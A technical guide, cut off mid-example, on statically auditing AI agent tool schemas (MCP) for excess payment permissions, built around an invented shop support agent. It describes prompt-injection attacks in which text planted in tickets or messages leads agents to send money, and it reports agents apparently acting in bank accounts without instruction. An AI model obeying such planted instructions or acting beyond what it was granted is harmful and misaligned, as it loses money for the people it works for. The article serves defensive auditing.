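# Static analysis of AI agent tool schemas for excess permissions such as payouts and money transfers

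## Agents, tools and excess permission

Static analysis of AI agent tool schemas means reading the definitions of an agent's tools, without running the tools, to work out what the agent could do with them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. It acts through tools, which are functions that read data, compute something or change something outside the agent. Every tool has a short machine-readable definition, from which a careful reader can often tell whether the tool can move money, how much it could move in one call, and whether the agent's job requires it.

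### From the model's decision to the executed call

An agent's language model only produces text. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a reasoning engine, typically a language model, and a harness. The harness is the surrounding software that interacts with the user, calls the model, keeps temporary storage and handles tool calls.

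Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to AI applications. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the host is the application that runs the model and sends its tool calls. According to the guide *MCP Concepts*, the host also decides which servers to connect to and which permissions to grant. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* compares an MCP server to a universal plug, since it wraps a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet and makes it available to any compatible agent. One server can offer many tools, so a developer who connects an agent to a payment server for one tool may well give it several others.

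Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent where her parcel is. The host has already sent each connected server a `tools/list` message and received the tool definitions. Each definition contains a name, a text description and an input schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. It may also contain an output schema for the results and annotations, which are the server author's hints about how the tool behaves. The host passes these definitions to the model along with the conversation. The model then writes a request with the name of one tool and a value for each argument, such as `get_order` with the order number 8841.

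At this point nothing has happened outside the host. The request is still text, and the host can check it, drop it or hold it until a human confirms it (an approval gate). If the host allows the request, it sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the function and returns the result, which the host passes to the model. The model may then answer the customer or request another call.

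The model never needs the credentials for a tool. The server usually holds them (for a payment tool, typically the shop's key to its payment provider) and spends the shop's money whenever an acceptable call arrives. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers tool calls, puts duties on both sides. Servers must validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. The wording on human oversight is weaker: there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a call. In a technical specification, "should" marks a strong recommendation, so the wording does not rule out a host that executes every call without asking anyone.

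A tool definition doesn't show whether an approval gate exists. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes an agent's action space, the set of actions its tools let it take in the world, from its autonomy, which depends on how someone has configured the system. The coding agent Claude Code, for instance, has settings that let it complete many steps from a single prompt, and changing them changes its autonomy without adding a tool. An auditor who has only the definitions can establish what the agent could do if no human stepped in, which is the worst case and a sensible place to start.

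### A support agent with five tools

The example throughout is an invented support agent for a shop. The agent must answer questions about orders and refund customers up to $200. The shop wrote the $200 limit into the model's instructions and connected the agent to a server with five tools.

| Tool | Arguments | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | `order_id` | Reads one order, including the ID of the charge that paid for it |
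| `search_tickets` | `query` | Returns support tickets, with the text that customers wrote in them |
| `create_payment_link` | `amount`, `currency` | Returns a URL at which someone can pay the shop |
| `create_refund` | `charge_id`, `amount` (no maximum) | Sends money from an earlier charge back to whoever paid it |
| `create_payout` | `amount`, `currency`, `destination` (free text) | Sends money from the shop's balance to a recipient; returns `payout_id` and `status` |

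The full definition of `create_payout` looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_payout",
  "description": "Send money from the shop's balance to a recipient.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "currency": { "type": "string" },
      "destination": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "currency", "destination"]
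  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payout_id": { "type": "string" },
      "status": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["payout_id", "status"]
  }
}
```

Both schemas use JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for describing the structure of data. A few of its keywords are enough to understand most tool definitions. `type` specifies the kind of value, such as `string` for text, `number` for numeric values, or `object` for a group of named values. `properties` lists the named values in an object and gives a schema for each. `required` lists the ones a call must include.

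Other keywords narrow the values, and `create_payout` has none of them. `enum` restricts an argument to a fixed list, so `"enum": ["USD"]` would hold the currency to US dollars. `maximum` sets the largest number that the schema accepts. `pattern` makes a text value match a regular expression, a compact notation for the form of a string: `"^acct_[0-9]{8}$"` would accept only `acct_` followed by exactly eight digits. (A pattern on `destination` would constrain less than it seems to, because a thief's account number can have the right form too. An `enum` of known accounts would do more.)

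JSON Schema sets no limit unless a keyword specifies one. The schema above therefore accepts an amount of 5 or 5,000,000, sent to any destination the model can write. The bare schema `{ "type": "object" }`, which the MCP specification permits for tools without parameters, accepts any set of named values. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), input and output schemas can use any keyword in the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, including `enum`, `maximum` and `pattern`. If a payout tool's schema has no maximum amount, its developer either chose not to set one or didn't think of it.

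The amount may still have a limit outside the tool definitions. A payment provider may refuse a refund that exceeds the original charge, and the server's code may reject a payout above some sum. Neither limit would appear in the definitions, so a reader who has only those should assume that the amount is unlimited.

### Static analysis and over-permission

Static analysis examines a tool's definition, or the code behind it, without running the tool. The alternative is to run the agent and watch what it does. This exercises the actual server and would reveal a limit missing from the definition within minutes. But a live test of `create_payout` sends money, and a test against a dummy account shows only what the dummy does. Tests also cover only the cases someone thought to try. Language models can respond differently to the same request, so a hundred harmless runs don't establish what the model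 will do on the next one, or after a customer writes something no tester imagined.

A schema defines every call a tool accepts, so an auditor can see that `create_payout` allows payouts of any amount to any destination before the agent handles any customers, and can check again whenever the definitions change. However, the audit is only as accurate as the definitions. If `get_order` also cancels orders and its description omits this, reading the schema will not reveal it, though analyzing the server's code might.

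The auditor looks for over-permission, which is the part of an agent's granted capabilities that its task does not need. If *G* is the set of all calls that the agent's tools accept and *N* is the set of all calls that its task could legitimately require, one can treat over-permission as the calls in *G* that are not in *N*.

Excess permission is measured in calls rather than tools. The shop's agent needs `create_refund`, so a count of unneeded tools would not flag it. But the task only needs refunds of up to $200, and the schema also accepts larger amounts, such as $201 or $20,000. Every refund above $200 is excess. The whole `create_payout` tool is excess because answering order questions and refunding customers never requires a payment to a free-text destination, so *N* contains no payouts. The instruction about $200 does not reduce the excess for either tool. It may well influence which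 call the model chooses, but the server will still accept the others.

The same gap appears when people give an agent their own login. Someone who gives an agent a bank password to get a summary of last month's spending has granted everything the password permits, including transfers. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed bank sources, that agents have acted in customers' accounts, apparently without instruction, and that banks are trying to restrict such agents to read access. The sourcing is thin, but restricting agents to read access is a clear way to shrink *G* toward *N*.

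### Why money is the telling case

Excess permission can lead to deleted files or unintended emails, but money is the clearest case to study because the harm can be measured. A payment tool's `amount` argument is a number, and static analysis can check whether the schema limits it. The worst outcome of a `delete_file` tool is much harder to determine from its definition. Payment tools are also no longer rare. The UK AI Security Institute counted over 1,200 MCP servers able to execute payments in January 2026, up from 46 a year earlier.

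Payments are also hard to reverse. On a blockchain there is usually no one who can reverse a transfer, which is why Stein singles out cryptocurrency transfer tools as a source of immediate, irreversible financial damage. Bank payments can be hard to recover too. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that in the United States, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure for commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. If the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even when it was unauthorized. A shop whose agent sent a payout with valid credentials would probably have to try to recover the money from the recipient. Similarly, the law presumes that consumers who give an agent their credentials authorized the resulting transfers, even those that go beyond what they intended. Card purchases offer somewhat more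 protection, since a consumer can dispute a charge for goods that never arrive.

A simple mistake in a single call can cause a large loss. ForkLog reported that in February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn that into $1 million. Strangers then created a token with the bot's name and directed its fees to the bot's wallet. Soon after, a user on X asked the bot for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The bot sent him all of its roughly 52 million tokens, which Hua and colleagues put at about $450,000 on the operator's estimate.

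The sum is uncertain. The incident monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization, gives $441,000 in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), and Noelle (2026), in *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For*, calls the larger figure a value "on paper". Hua and colleagues also rely on the operator's blog post for the story. The basic account is still instructive. The bot's transfer to a stranger was meant to be small, but the quantity was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, and nothing between the model and the ledger stopped the call. Hua and colleagues note that a check on the amount or the recipient would work here without establishing what the agent intended. A `maximum` in an input schema can limit the amount in the same way, provided that the server enforces it.

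It is hard to say how common such mistakes are. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, a 2026 paper on agents that sign blockchain transactions, reports that naively wrapping signing tools in an agent "reliably produces money-burning failure modes". Its list of failures comes from 108 live operations by one wallet system, so it shows that the failures happen but not how often they would occur with other agents.

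An agent can also make the wrong call because an attacker told it to. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so an attacker can plant a command in a web page, an invoice or an email (a prompt injection). Hua and colleagues describe a theft in which a bot with access to a crypto wallet obeyed a transfer instruction hidden in a message. Stein points out that an agent can act on a planted instruction only if it has a tool to do so. An agent that can only look up orders, for example, cannot carry out a planted instruction to transfer money.

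Better models help, but the tools' permissions still matter. In a small test in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), two Claude models operating a wallet resisted most of the planted instructions, but both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge (a service that supposedly moves funds between blockchains). Only an allowlist or a transaction check outside the model blocked it. The shop agent's tool definitions include no such check. The agent reads customers' messages through `search_tickets`, and `create_payout` accepts any destination they name.

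## Collecting tool definitions and checking their declared risk hints

The shop example gives all five tool definitions, but a real auditor has to collect them first. The rest of the audit will miss any payout tool whose definition was not collected. Definitions can come from the live server, its source code or its documentation. The live server is usually the best source because the host passes the server's reply to the model, though that reply can be incomplete too.

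### Asking the live server

A `tools/list` request returns definitions without running any tool. Here is a possible reply from the shop's server, with the schemas cut down:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "tools": [
      { "name": "get_order", "description": "Read one order.",
        "inputSchema": { "type": "object" } },
      { "name": "search_tickets", "description": "Search support tickets.",
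        "inputSchema": { "type": "object" } }
    ],
    "nextCursor": "page-2"
  }
}
```

An auditor who stopped here would have two harmless tools and none of the three that involve money. The `nextCursor` field means the list continues on another page, so the auditor has to repeat the request with each new cursor value until a reply doesn't include the field.

The Model Context Protocol specification also allows a server to vary its tool list with the authorization on the request, for example by returning only the tools that the caller's key permits. If the auditor uses a read-only key and the agent has a full-access one, the auditor may not see `create_payout`. The auditor should therefore send the request with the agent's own credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision no longer allows the list to differ between connections, but servers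 on older revisions may still do so.

A live request needs a running server, and a newly downloaded package often doesn't start one successfully. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) launched 400 randomly chosen server packages once each, with no repairs and no credentials. Only 195 completed the opening handshake. Of the rest, 150 failed to start properly, 53 required credentials and 2 were unavailable. This matters less to a team auditing its own working agent than to someone reviewing a package before installing it. Launching a local server executes its code even if nobody calls a tool, so it makes sense for that reviewer to use an isolated machine.

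Tool definitions can change after the review. Suppose the auditor collects the shop's definitions on Monday and the server's developer adds `create_transfer` on Tuesday. A server that supports change notices should send one, but only subscribed clients will receive it. The host may also keep using the old list for a while, since the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lets clients cache it for as long as the server's `ttlMs` value permits. The auditor can catch such changes by saving the full reply with its date, computing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each definition, and repeating the request on a schedule. Comparing hashes by tool name will reveal new tools and less obvious edits, such as the removal of a `maximum`.

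It is tempting to recheck only the servers that change often. Bharti, whose measurements Afsar cites, followed the descriptions of 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for about 89 days and found that the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. A schedule restricted to those servers would have missed the other 39%. (These were registry descriptions of whole servers. Tool definitions may change at a different rate.)

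`tools/list` covers only one server, so the auditor has to call it on each server the agent uses. Two servers may each offer a `create_refund`, so the auditor should record the server with every tool name. Some hosts also have built-in tools, such as code execution, which no MCP server lists. The auditor has to get those from the host's configuration.

### Source code and documentation

Source code is available without credentials or a running server. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,831 MCP servers and extracted their tool definitions by matching patterns in each program's syntax tree, a structured representation of the code. This is feasible at scale because developers usually register tools in recognizable ways, such as a `@mcp.tool()` marker above a function or a call to `server.addTool()`.

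The code also lets an auditor compare a definition with the function behind it, which often reveals errors or omissions. Wang and colleagues found wrong parameter meanings in 3,449 servers and missing descriptions of return values in 3,093. A live tool list would contain the same wrong descriptions but no code to check them against.

Some servers build their definitions at runtime, perhaps from a configuration file or another company's API, so their code contains no finished definition to extract. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) excluded such projects from their survey in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, for this reason or a similar one. An automatic extractor can also miss tools registered in an unusual way. The published code may also differ from the code that runs. Of the 24,135 servers in Afsar's August 2026 census of the registry,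 12,004 were available only as remote services, where an outsider generally can't verify which version the operator has deployed.

Documentation is the weakest of the three sources, although it sometimes explains behavior that a schema leaves out. In PayPal's *Agent tools reference*, the `create_refund` tool takes the ID of a captured payment, an optional amount and an optional currency. If the caller omits the amount, PayPal refunds the whole purchase. Someone reading only the schema would see that the amount is optional but could easily misjudge the effect of omitting it.

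Second-hand documentation is riskier because it can omit a tool's parameters. PolicyLayer's *create_refund*, a record in a vendor's registry of tools, lists the PayPal tool with zero parameters and gives an example call with no arguments. An auditor who relied on it would conclude that the tool has no amount to limit. Stripe's package page on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, is accurate but describes `refunds.create` only as "Create a new refund" and gives no schema.

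I would still not skip the documentation altogether.

If the vendor documents a tool that is missing from the live list, the auditor may have used the wrong key, or the next upgrade may add the tool.

### What real definitions contain

Two 2026 surveys give an idea of what an auditor will find. Shi and colleagues selected 100 GitHub servers by star ranking and manual screening, then retrieved their tool definitions with a small client. Afsar drew servers at random and used the 195 that started.

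| | Shi and colleagues | Afsar |
|---|---|---|
| Source of servers | Popular GitHub projects | Random npm packages from the official registry |
| Servers | 100 | 195 |
| Tools | 1,856 | 2,766 |
| Tools without annotations | 82.5% | 58.8% |

All 1,856 tools in the GitHub sample had a name, a description and an input schema. Only 234 had an output schema and 325 had annotations. The lack of output schemas makes payment tools harder to identify, because a `payout_id` in the result is good evidence that a call creates a payout.

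Shi and colleagues found that 65% of tool descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, in about 15 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of one). Only 7% included security information such as access limits or warnings against misuse. Parameter descriptions were more informative, with 77% containing some operational constraint, so an auditor should read those too. But a parameter description such as "at most 200" is only advice to the model, like the $200 limit in the shop's instructions.

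Afsar found no fatal JSON Schema violations in any of the 2,766 tools, meaning no missing schemas, invalid types or malformed lists of required arguments. An analyzer can therefore parse nearly every schema it encounters. But a valid schema is not evidence that a tool is safe, since the shop's `create_payout` has one too.

The popular GitHub projects annotated their tools much less than the servers in either of Afsar's samples. This gap between the surveys is surprising at first, because one would expect popular projects to annotate more, and Afsar's data suggest that they do. In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, 41.5% of tools had no annotations, compared with 58.8% in the random sample.

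Timing probably explains part of it. Annotations only entered the protocol in March 2025, and projects with many stars have often been around for a while. Shi and colleagues searched for vulnerabilities in February 2026 and probably collected their definitions around then, whereas Afsar used a registry snapshot from August 22. Practice was changing between those dates. Even the protocol's official example server, Everything, had annotations on just one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when its maintainers merged *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* by the developer olaservo (2026).

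The samples also cover different software. Afsar tested only npm packages that run locally and start without credentials, while Shi and colleagues did not restrict packaging in this way. A few large servers can also change the result substantially. In Afsar's sample, every server with tools had annotations on either all of them (72 servers) or none (122), and the largest server had 300 tools. If that server had been in the other group, the overall rate would have shifted by about 11 percentage points. Neither survey shows how much each factor contributes.

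Neither percentage is very informative about payment tools. Afsar supplied no keys, which payment servers normally need. Shi and colleagues sorted their servers into eight application categories, none of which was finance.

### The four hints and whom to believe

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four true-or-false hints about a tool's behavior. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for MCP's official C# library, defines them as follows.

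| Hint | Default | Meaning of the opposite value |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | `false` | `true`: the tool creates, updates and deletes nothing in any system |
| `destructiveHint` | `true` | `false`: the tool makes only additive changes |
| `idempotentHint` | `false` | `true`: repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect |
| `openWorldHint` | `true` | `false`: the tool deals with a closed, well-defined set of entities |

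Each hint defaults to its riskier value. A host that follows the defaults treats an unannotated tool as one that changes things, may destroy them, has a new effect on each call and reaches outside parties. The missing annotations in the two surveys are therefore less alarming than they look if hosts follow the defaults, but the Model Context Protocol blog acknowledges that clients vary in how strictly they do so.

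A hint can therefore only lower the risk that a host assumes. Setting `destructiveHint` to `true` repeats the default, while setting it to `false` may remove a confirmation prompt, since some hosts use hints to decide which calls need approval.

The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the hints were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust, and Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise left each client to decide what it trusts. According to the same blog, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust, so the shop endorsed its payment server's hints by connecting to the server.

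If an author explicitly marks a tool called `sync_balances` as destructive, an auditor should take the warning seriously, since authors have little reason to exaggerate the danger of their own tools. The auditor should trust a hint that a tool is safe only if the code or a test supports it.

### What the hints miss about payments

If the shop's developer annotates `create_payout`, `readOnlyHint` has to be `false` because the tool creates a payout. The right value for `destructiveHint` is much less clear. A payout adds a record to a ledger and deletes nothing, and the MCP blog advises authors to set `destructiveHint: false` on additive operations, so a conscientious developer could mark a tool that can empty the shop's account as non-destructive. Another developer might choose `true` because a payout lowers the balance, which is a change to an existing value. Both readings are defensible,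 but neither addresses the shop's concern about whether it can get its money back, because the definition covers what happens to data.

`idempotentHint` is more useful for payments because it concerns whether a retry pays twice. Two identical calls to `create_payout` presumably send two payouts, so the right value is `false`. A refund tool that accepts partial amounts is not idempotent either, because repeating a call can refund more money. Stripe's *Create a refund* explains that a merchant can refund part of a charge repeatedly until nothing is left, after which further attempts raise an error. On a $100 charge, a $40 refund succeeds twice and fails the third time because only $20 remains. A tool that always refunds the full charge is arguably idempotent, since the second call changes nothing.

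Stripe sends refunds to the customer's original card, so an author could reasonably describe a refund tool's world as closed. That would be wrong for `create_payout`, which accepts any destination. The hint can also mislead on tools that move no money. An author might mark `search_tickets` as closed because it searches the shop's own database, but strangers wrote the tickets and may have put instructions in them.

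Published examples of refund tools are annotated inconsistently. Glama, a catalogue of MCP servers, lists one refund tool with `destructiveHint` set to `true`. It also lists *createRefund*, from a third-party server for the shop platform Shopify, and *refund*, which refunds a Stripe payment given only its ID. Neither has annotations. Three catalogue entries are too few to establish a general pattern. The official vendors would be better models, but PayPal's entry for `create_refund` and Stripe's list on npm don't include hints, so an auditor would have to send `tools/list` to their servers or read the code to see how they annotate their tools.

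MCP may eventually get better hints. In March 2026, the MCP blog listed five open proposals, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI wrote after running into gaps in production. In April, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up an interest group, which can make recommendations but can't change the specification. The charter's agenda has four draft proposals, covering trust and sensitivity, a comprehensive set of annotations, checks before a call, and model preferences. A later copy of the charter still lists the original four hints as the current set.

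A `reversibleHint`, the idea most relevant to payments, is at an even earlier stage. A blog post on Model Context Protocol annotations describes a community discussion of it, also from March. The hint would separate actions a user can undo from those nobody can. This would settle the dispute over `create_payout`, since an irreversible payout would get `false` whether or not it counts as destructive. The tool's author would still declare the value, which would be the same for a payout of $5 as for one of $5 million. The charter leaves open whether the protocol should have annotations that change between calls. Meanwhile, a company that runs both the server and the host can record reversibility in a tool's `_meta` field, which accepts custom keys, although other companies' hosts will ignore it.

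### Flagging hints that contradict the schema

Even unreliable hints can reveal errors when an auditor compares them with the rest of the definition. The auditor flags a tool whenever an explicit hint indicates low risk but the name, description or schemas contain evidence against that hint.

| Reassuring hint | Evidence against it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | A verb such as "send", "pay" or "refund"; a result with the ID of a new object | `get_refund` contains the word "refund" and only reads |
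| `destructiveHint: false` | A verb such as "delete" or "overwrite"; any outgoing payment | The author counts payments as additive |
| `idempotentHint: true` | An amount, with no argument that identifies a repeated request | The server detects duplicates itself |
| `openWorldHint: false` | A free-text recipient, web address or email address | The server accepts only known recipients |

After flagging a hint, the auditor uses the default value instead until someone has checked the code. Innocent explanations for the hint are a reason to check the code, but they aren't enough to clear the tool.

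Suppose `create_payout` arrived with these annotations:

```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": false,
  "idempotentHint": true,
  "openWorldHint": false
}
```

`readOnlyHint` is set correctly, but the rule flags the other three hints. `destructiveHint: false` is consistent with the official advice, so the developer may not have made a mistake, but the auditor should still restore `true` because the tool sends money out. `idempotentHint: true` conflicts with an input schema that has an amount but no request identifier, because a host that relied on the hint might retry after a timeout and pay twice. `openWorldHint: false` conflicts with the free-text `destination`.

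A program that applies the rule must check the hints as the author wrote them, before filling in any defaults. Otherwise every read-only tool that omits `destructiveHint` will appear to be both read-only and destructive, producing many false alarms. If the author set both hints to `true`, the conflict is real and worth flagging. An auditor can also check whether all of a server's tools have identical hints. If `get_order` and `create_payout` share the same four values, someone probably copied them without considering either tool.

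A flag doesn't show which part of the definition is wrong. Wang and colleagues found many inaccurate parameter descriptions, so sometimes the hint will be right and the description wrong. The rule is much better at catching carelessness than deceit, because the same author writes the name, the schema and the hints. Someone who wanted to hide a payout could call the tool `sync_records`, have it accept a single free-form `data` object and mark it as read-only. The rule would not flag this definition because no part of it conflicts with another.

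## Reading names and schemas for the power to move money

A tool's name, description and schemas usually contain enough evidence to tell whether it moves money, even if the author omitted the annotations or set them wrongly. No single clue is reliable, so the auditor checks each field and combines the clues. `transfer_call` probably belongs to a phone system, and an `amount` could be a weight in grams, but a tool called `transfer` that takes an `amount` and a `currency` almost certainly moves money.

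### Names and descriptions

Splitting each name into words before matching lets one word list cover several naming styles. `create_refund`, `createRefund` and `refunds.create` all contain "create" and either "refund" or "refunds". Matching whole words also prevents false hits, such as the "pay" in `validate_payload`.

The obvious words to look for are pay, transfer, send, refund, withdraw, charge, buy and trade, but many servers use verbs too general to help. Stripe's tool list on npm pairs nouns with `create`, `read` and `update`, so the analysis has to rely on the noun. `refunds.create` gives money back, `invoices.create` requests payment, and `balance.read` only looks up the balance. `coupons.create` is easy to overlook because it transfers nothing, but an agent that hands out large discounts can cost a shop as much as one that hands out refunds.

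Using some tools loses money even though their names contain no payment word. Workato's *Stripe Billing Operations*, which documents the integration company's ready-made server, lists a tool called `accept_dispute`. A merchant uses it to concede a cardholder's claim against a charge instead of fighting it, and the customer keeps the disputed money. A search for payment verbs would miss this tool, but its description contains the word "funds", so the auditor should also search descriptions for nouns such as funds, money, balance and fee.

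Words such as get, list, search and read suggest that a tool only retrieves information. `get_refund` probably just looks up a refund, but the auditor can't be sure without the code. According to *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), the descriptions of 9.93% of tools did not match their code, and 775 of the 2,214 servers in the dataset had at least one such tool. Just 8.27% of the servers accounted for 60.30% of the mismatches, so one wrong description is a reason to be more suspicious of the others on the same server.

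### Arguments that carry money

The input schema is often stronger evidence than the name, because a payment tool needs the details of the payment as input. Stein had a language model sort MCP servers by their payment functions, using a prompt that gives typical sets of payment arguments. One set is an amount, a recipient address and a payment method. Others combine an invoice ID with a card token, or a wallet address with an amount and a gas price (the fee rate for a blockchain transaction).

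| Argument | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| `amount` with `currency` | The tool deals with money, in either direction |
| `recipient`, `destination`, `wallet_address` | The tool sends money to someone |
| `charge_id`, `payment_id`, `invoice_id` | The tool acts on an existing transaction |
| `card_token` | The tool charges a card, using a stand-in for its number |
| `private_key` | The tool can sign any transaction for a crypto wallet |

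A private key is the most serious of these, since whoever has it controls everything in the wallet. If the key is an argument, the model must have it in its context to make the call, and a prompt injection could extract it from there. Storing the key in the server's configuration is safer, but then the tool definition shows only ordinary arguments such as a recipient and an amount. A tool may therefore be able to spend money even if its schema contains no credentials.

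A tool without an amount parameter isn't necessarily safe either. A tool called `withdraw_all` might take only a destination, and it would be more dangerous than one that also takes an amount.

### How much, and to whom

Once the auditor knows that a tool moves money, the schema may also limit the damage from one call. The recipient usually matters most.

| Recipient argument | Example | Who can receive the money |
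|---|---|---|
| None | `create_refund` with a `charge_id` | Whoever paid that charge |
| Fixed list | `destination` with an `enum` of three accounts | The holders of those accounts |
| ID of a known party | `supplier_id` | Any supplier on file |
| Free text | `destination` in `create_payout` | Anyone |

tianpan.co's *Tool Schema Design Is Your Blast Radius*, a post on a developer's blog, illustrates the same range with email. In `send_email_to_self`, the server fills in the current user's address, so the model has no recipient to get wrong. `send_email_to_team_member` takes a colleague's ID, and only the most permissive version accepts an arbitrary address. A planted instruction can't redirect a value that the model doesn't supply.

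However, an ID is weaker evidence than an `enum`, because `supplier_id` and `destination` may both be plain strings in a schema, differing only in name. The auditor has to check in the code that the server looks up the supplier and rejects unknown ones.

For the amount, the auditor looks for `maximum`, its variant `exclusiveMaximum` (which excludes the limit itself) or an `enum` of permitted sums. Suppose the shop's developer adds `"maximum": 200` to both `create_refund` and `create_payout`. This looks like a $200 limit, but several details can defeat it:

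- **Text amounts.** In JSON Schema, `maximum` applies only to numbers. Some payment interfaces take amounts as text, such as `"19.99"`, to avoid rounding errors. On an argument of type `string`, `maximum` has no effect at all, and a `pattern` would have to restrict the number of digits instead.
- **Optional amounts.** A limit on an optional argument doesn't apply if the call omits the argument. With PayPal's refund tool, that means a full refund.
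- **Currency.** `create_payout` accepts any text as the currency. A payout of 200 is modest in dollars but would be worth millions in bitcoin, if the payment provider supports it.
- **Cents.** Many payment interfaces count in a currency's smallest unit, so `"maximum": 200` may mean $2 and `"maximum": 20000` may mean $200. An `integer` type suggests cents and `number` suggests dollars, though neither is conclusive.

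An auditor who confuses dollars with cents misreads a limit by a factor of 100. Reading 20,000 cents as $20,000 raises a false alarm. The opposite mistake is worse because it makes a $20,000 limit look like $200. If neither the description nor the code shows the unit, the auditor should assume the larger sum.

Without a `minimum`, the schema also accepts negative amounts, and the auditor would have to read the code to learn what the server does with a payout of -50. A `pattern` can be looser than it appears, because JSON Schema patterns match anywhere in the text unless `^` and `$` mark its beginning and end. For example, `acct_[0-9]{8}` accepts any string that contains such an account number.

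### What the result reveals

A tool that returns a URL and little else has probably created a payment request, since someone still has to open the link and pay. A transaction ID with a status suggests that the call itself starts the payment. `create_payout` returns `payout_id` and `status`, which is strong evidence that it executes the payout. If the schema lists the possible statuses, "pending" and "paid" fit an immediate payment, while "awaiting_approval" suggests that someone reviews payouts first.

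A URL doesn't always indicate a payment request, because completed payments often come with a link to a receipt. The auditor should treat a URL as a sign of a payment request only if the tool has no recipient argument and returns no transaction status.

Results also matter for tools that only read. If `get_order` returned the customer's bank account number, its output would be sensitive even though the tool can't move money. In the shop, it returns the ID of a charge, which `create_refund` needs.

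Output schemas are rare, as the survey by Shi and colleagues showed, so the auditor often has to infer from a tool's description what it returns. Under a proposal published by Model Context Protocol, an output schema no longer has to describe an object. A payment link tool could then declare its result as a single string in URL format, which a program that searches only for property names would miss.

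### The checks as pseudocode

The checks below combine these clues. `flatten` collects every argument in a schema, including those in nested objects, and is harder to write than it sounds.

```
MOVES   = pay, payout, transfer, send, refund, withdraw, charge, buy, trade
REVERSE = refund, reverse
READS   = get, list, search, read
ASKS    = link, invoice, checkout
AMOUNT  = amount, price, total
PARTY   = destination, recipient, to, payee, wallet_address
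EARLIER = charge_id, payment_id, capture_id
SECRET  = card_token, private_key
OPEN    = url, sql, command, script

check(tool):
    words  = split(tool.name)
    inputs = flatten(tool.inputSchema)
    output = flatten(tool.outputSchema)     # empty if missing

    if inputs has free text in OPEN:
        flag "open-ended"

    if words has READS and inputs lacks AMOUNT:
        kind = "reads"
    else if words has REVERSE and inputs has EARLIER:
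        kind = "returns money"
    else if inputs has AMOUNT and (PARTY or SECRET):
        kind = "pays"
    else if inputs has AMOUNT and (output has url or words has ASKS):
        kind = "requests payment"
    else if words has MOVES or inputs has AMOUNT:
        kind = "unclear"
    else:
        kind = "no sign of money"

    if kind is "returns money", "pays" or "unclear":
        if the amount is missing, optional or has no maximum:
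            flag "no limit on amount"
        if inputs has currency as free text:
            flag "any currency"
        if inputs has PARTY as free text:
            flag "any recipient"
```

On the shop's five tools, the checks produce these results:

| Tool | Deciding clue | Kind | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | "get", no amount | Reads | None |
| `search_tickets` | "search", no amount | Reads | None |
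| `create_payment_link` | Amount, no recipient, returns a URL | Requests payment | None |
| `create_refund` | "refund" with a `charge_id` | Returns money | No limit on amount |
| `create_payout` | Amount with a `destination` | Pays | No limit on amount, any currency, any recipient |

The three money tools differ in where the money can go. Their names all begin with `create` and they all take an amount, so neither clue separates them. `create_payment_link` has no argument for a recipient and returns a URL, so the money can only come in. `create_refund` takes a `charge_id`, which ties the recipient to an earlier payment. `create_payout` takes a free-text destination, so the money can go to anyone.

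The checks are ordered to risk false alarms rather than miss a payout tool, because an auditor can dismiss a false alarm after a few minutes of reading, but a missed payout tool could empty the account. For example, an invoice tool might take an amount and the email address of the customer who should pay. If its schema calls that address `recipient`, the checks will wrongly classify the tool as one that sends money. Testing for a URL first would avoid this error, but the checks would then mistake a payout tool that returns a link to a receipt for one that only requests payment.

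If the link tool had no output schema, the word "link" in its name would still give the right result. If it were also named just `create_payment`, the result would be "unclear", and someone would have to read the description. The checks also return "unclear" for `send_email`, because "send" is on the list of money words. They miss `accept_dispute`, returning "no sign of money". Adding "dispute" to the list would fix that, but it would also falsely flag a tool that only submits evidence.

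### Tools that hide their payment functions

The shop's schemas are flat and have sensible argument names. Suppose a different server offers a tool called `manage_orders` with this input schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "action": { "enum": ["status", "refund", "payout"] },
    "payments": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": { "$ref": "#/$defs/payment" }
    }
  },
  "required": ["action"],
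  "$defs": {
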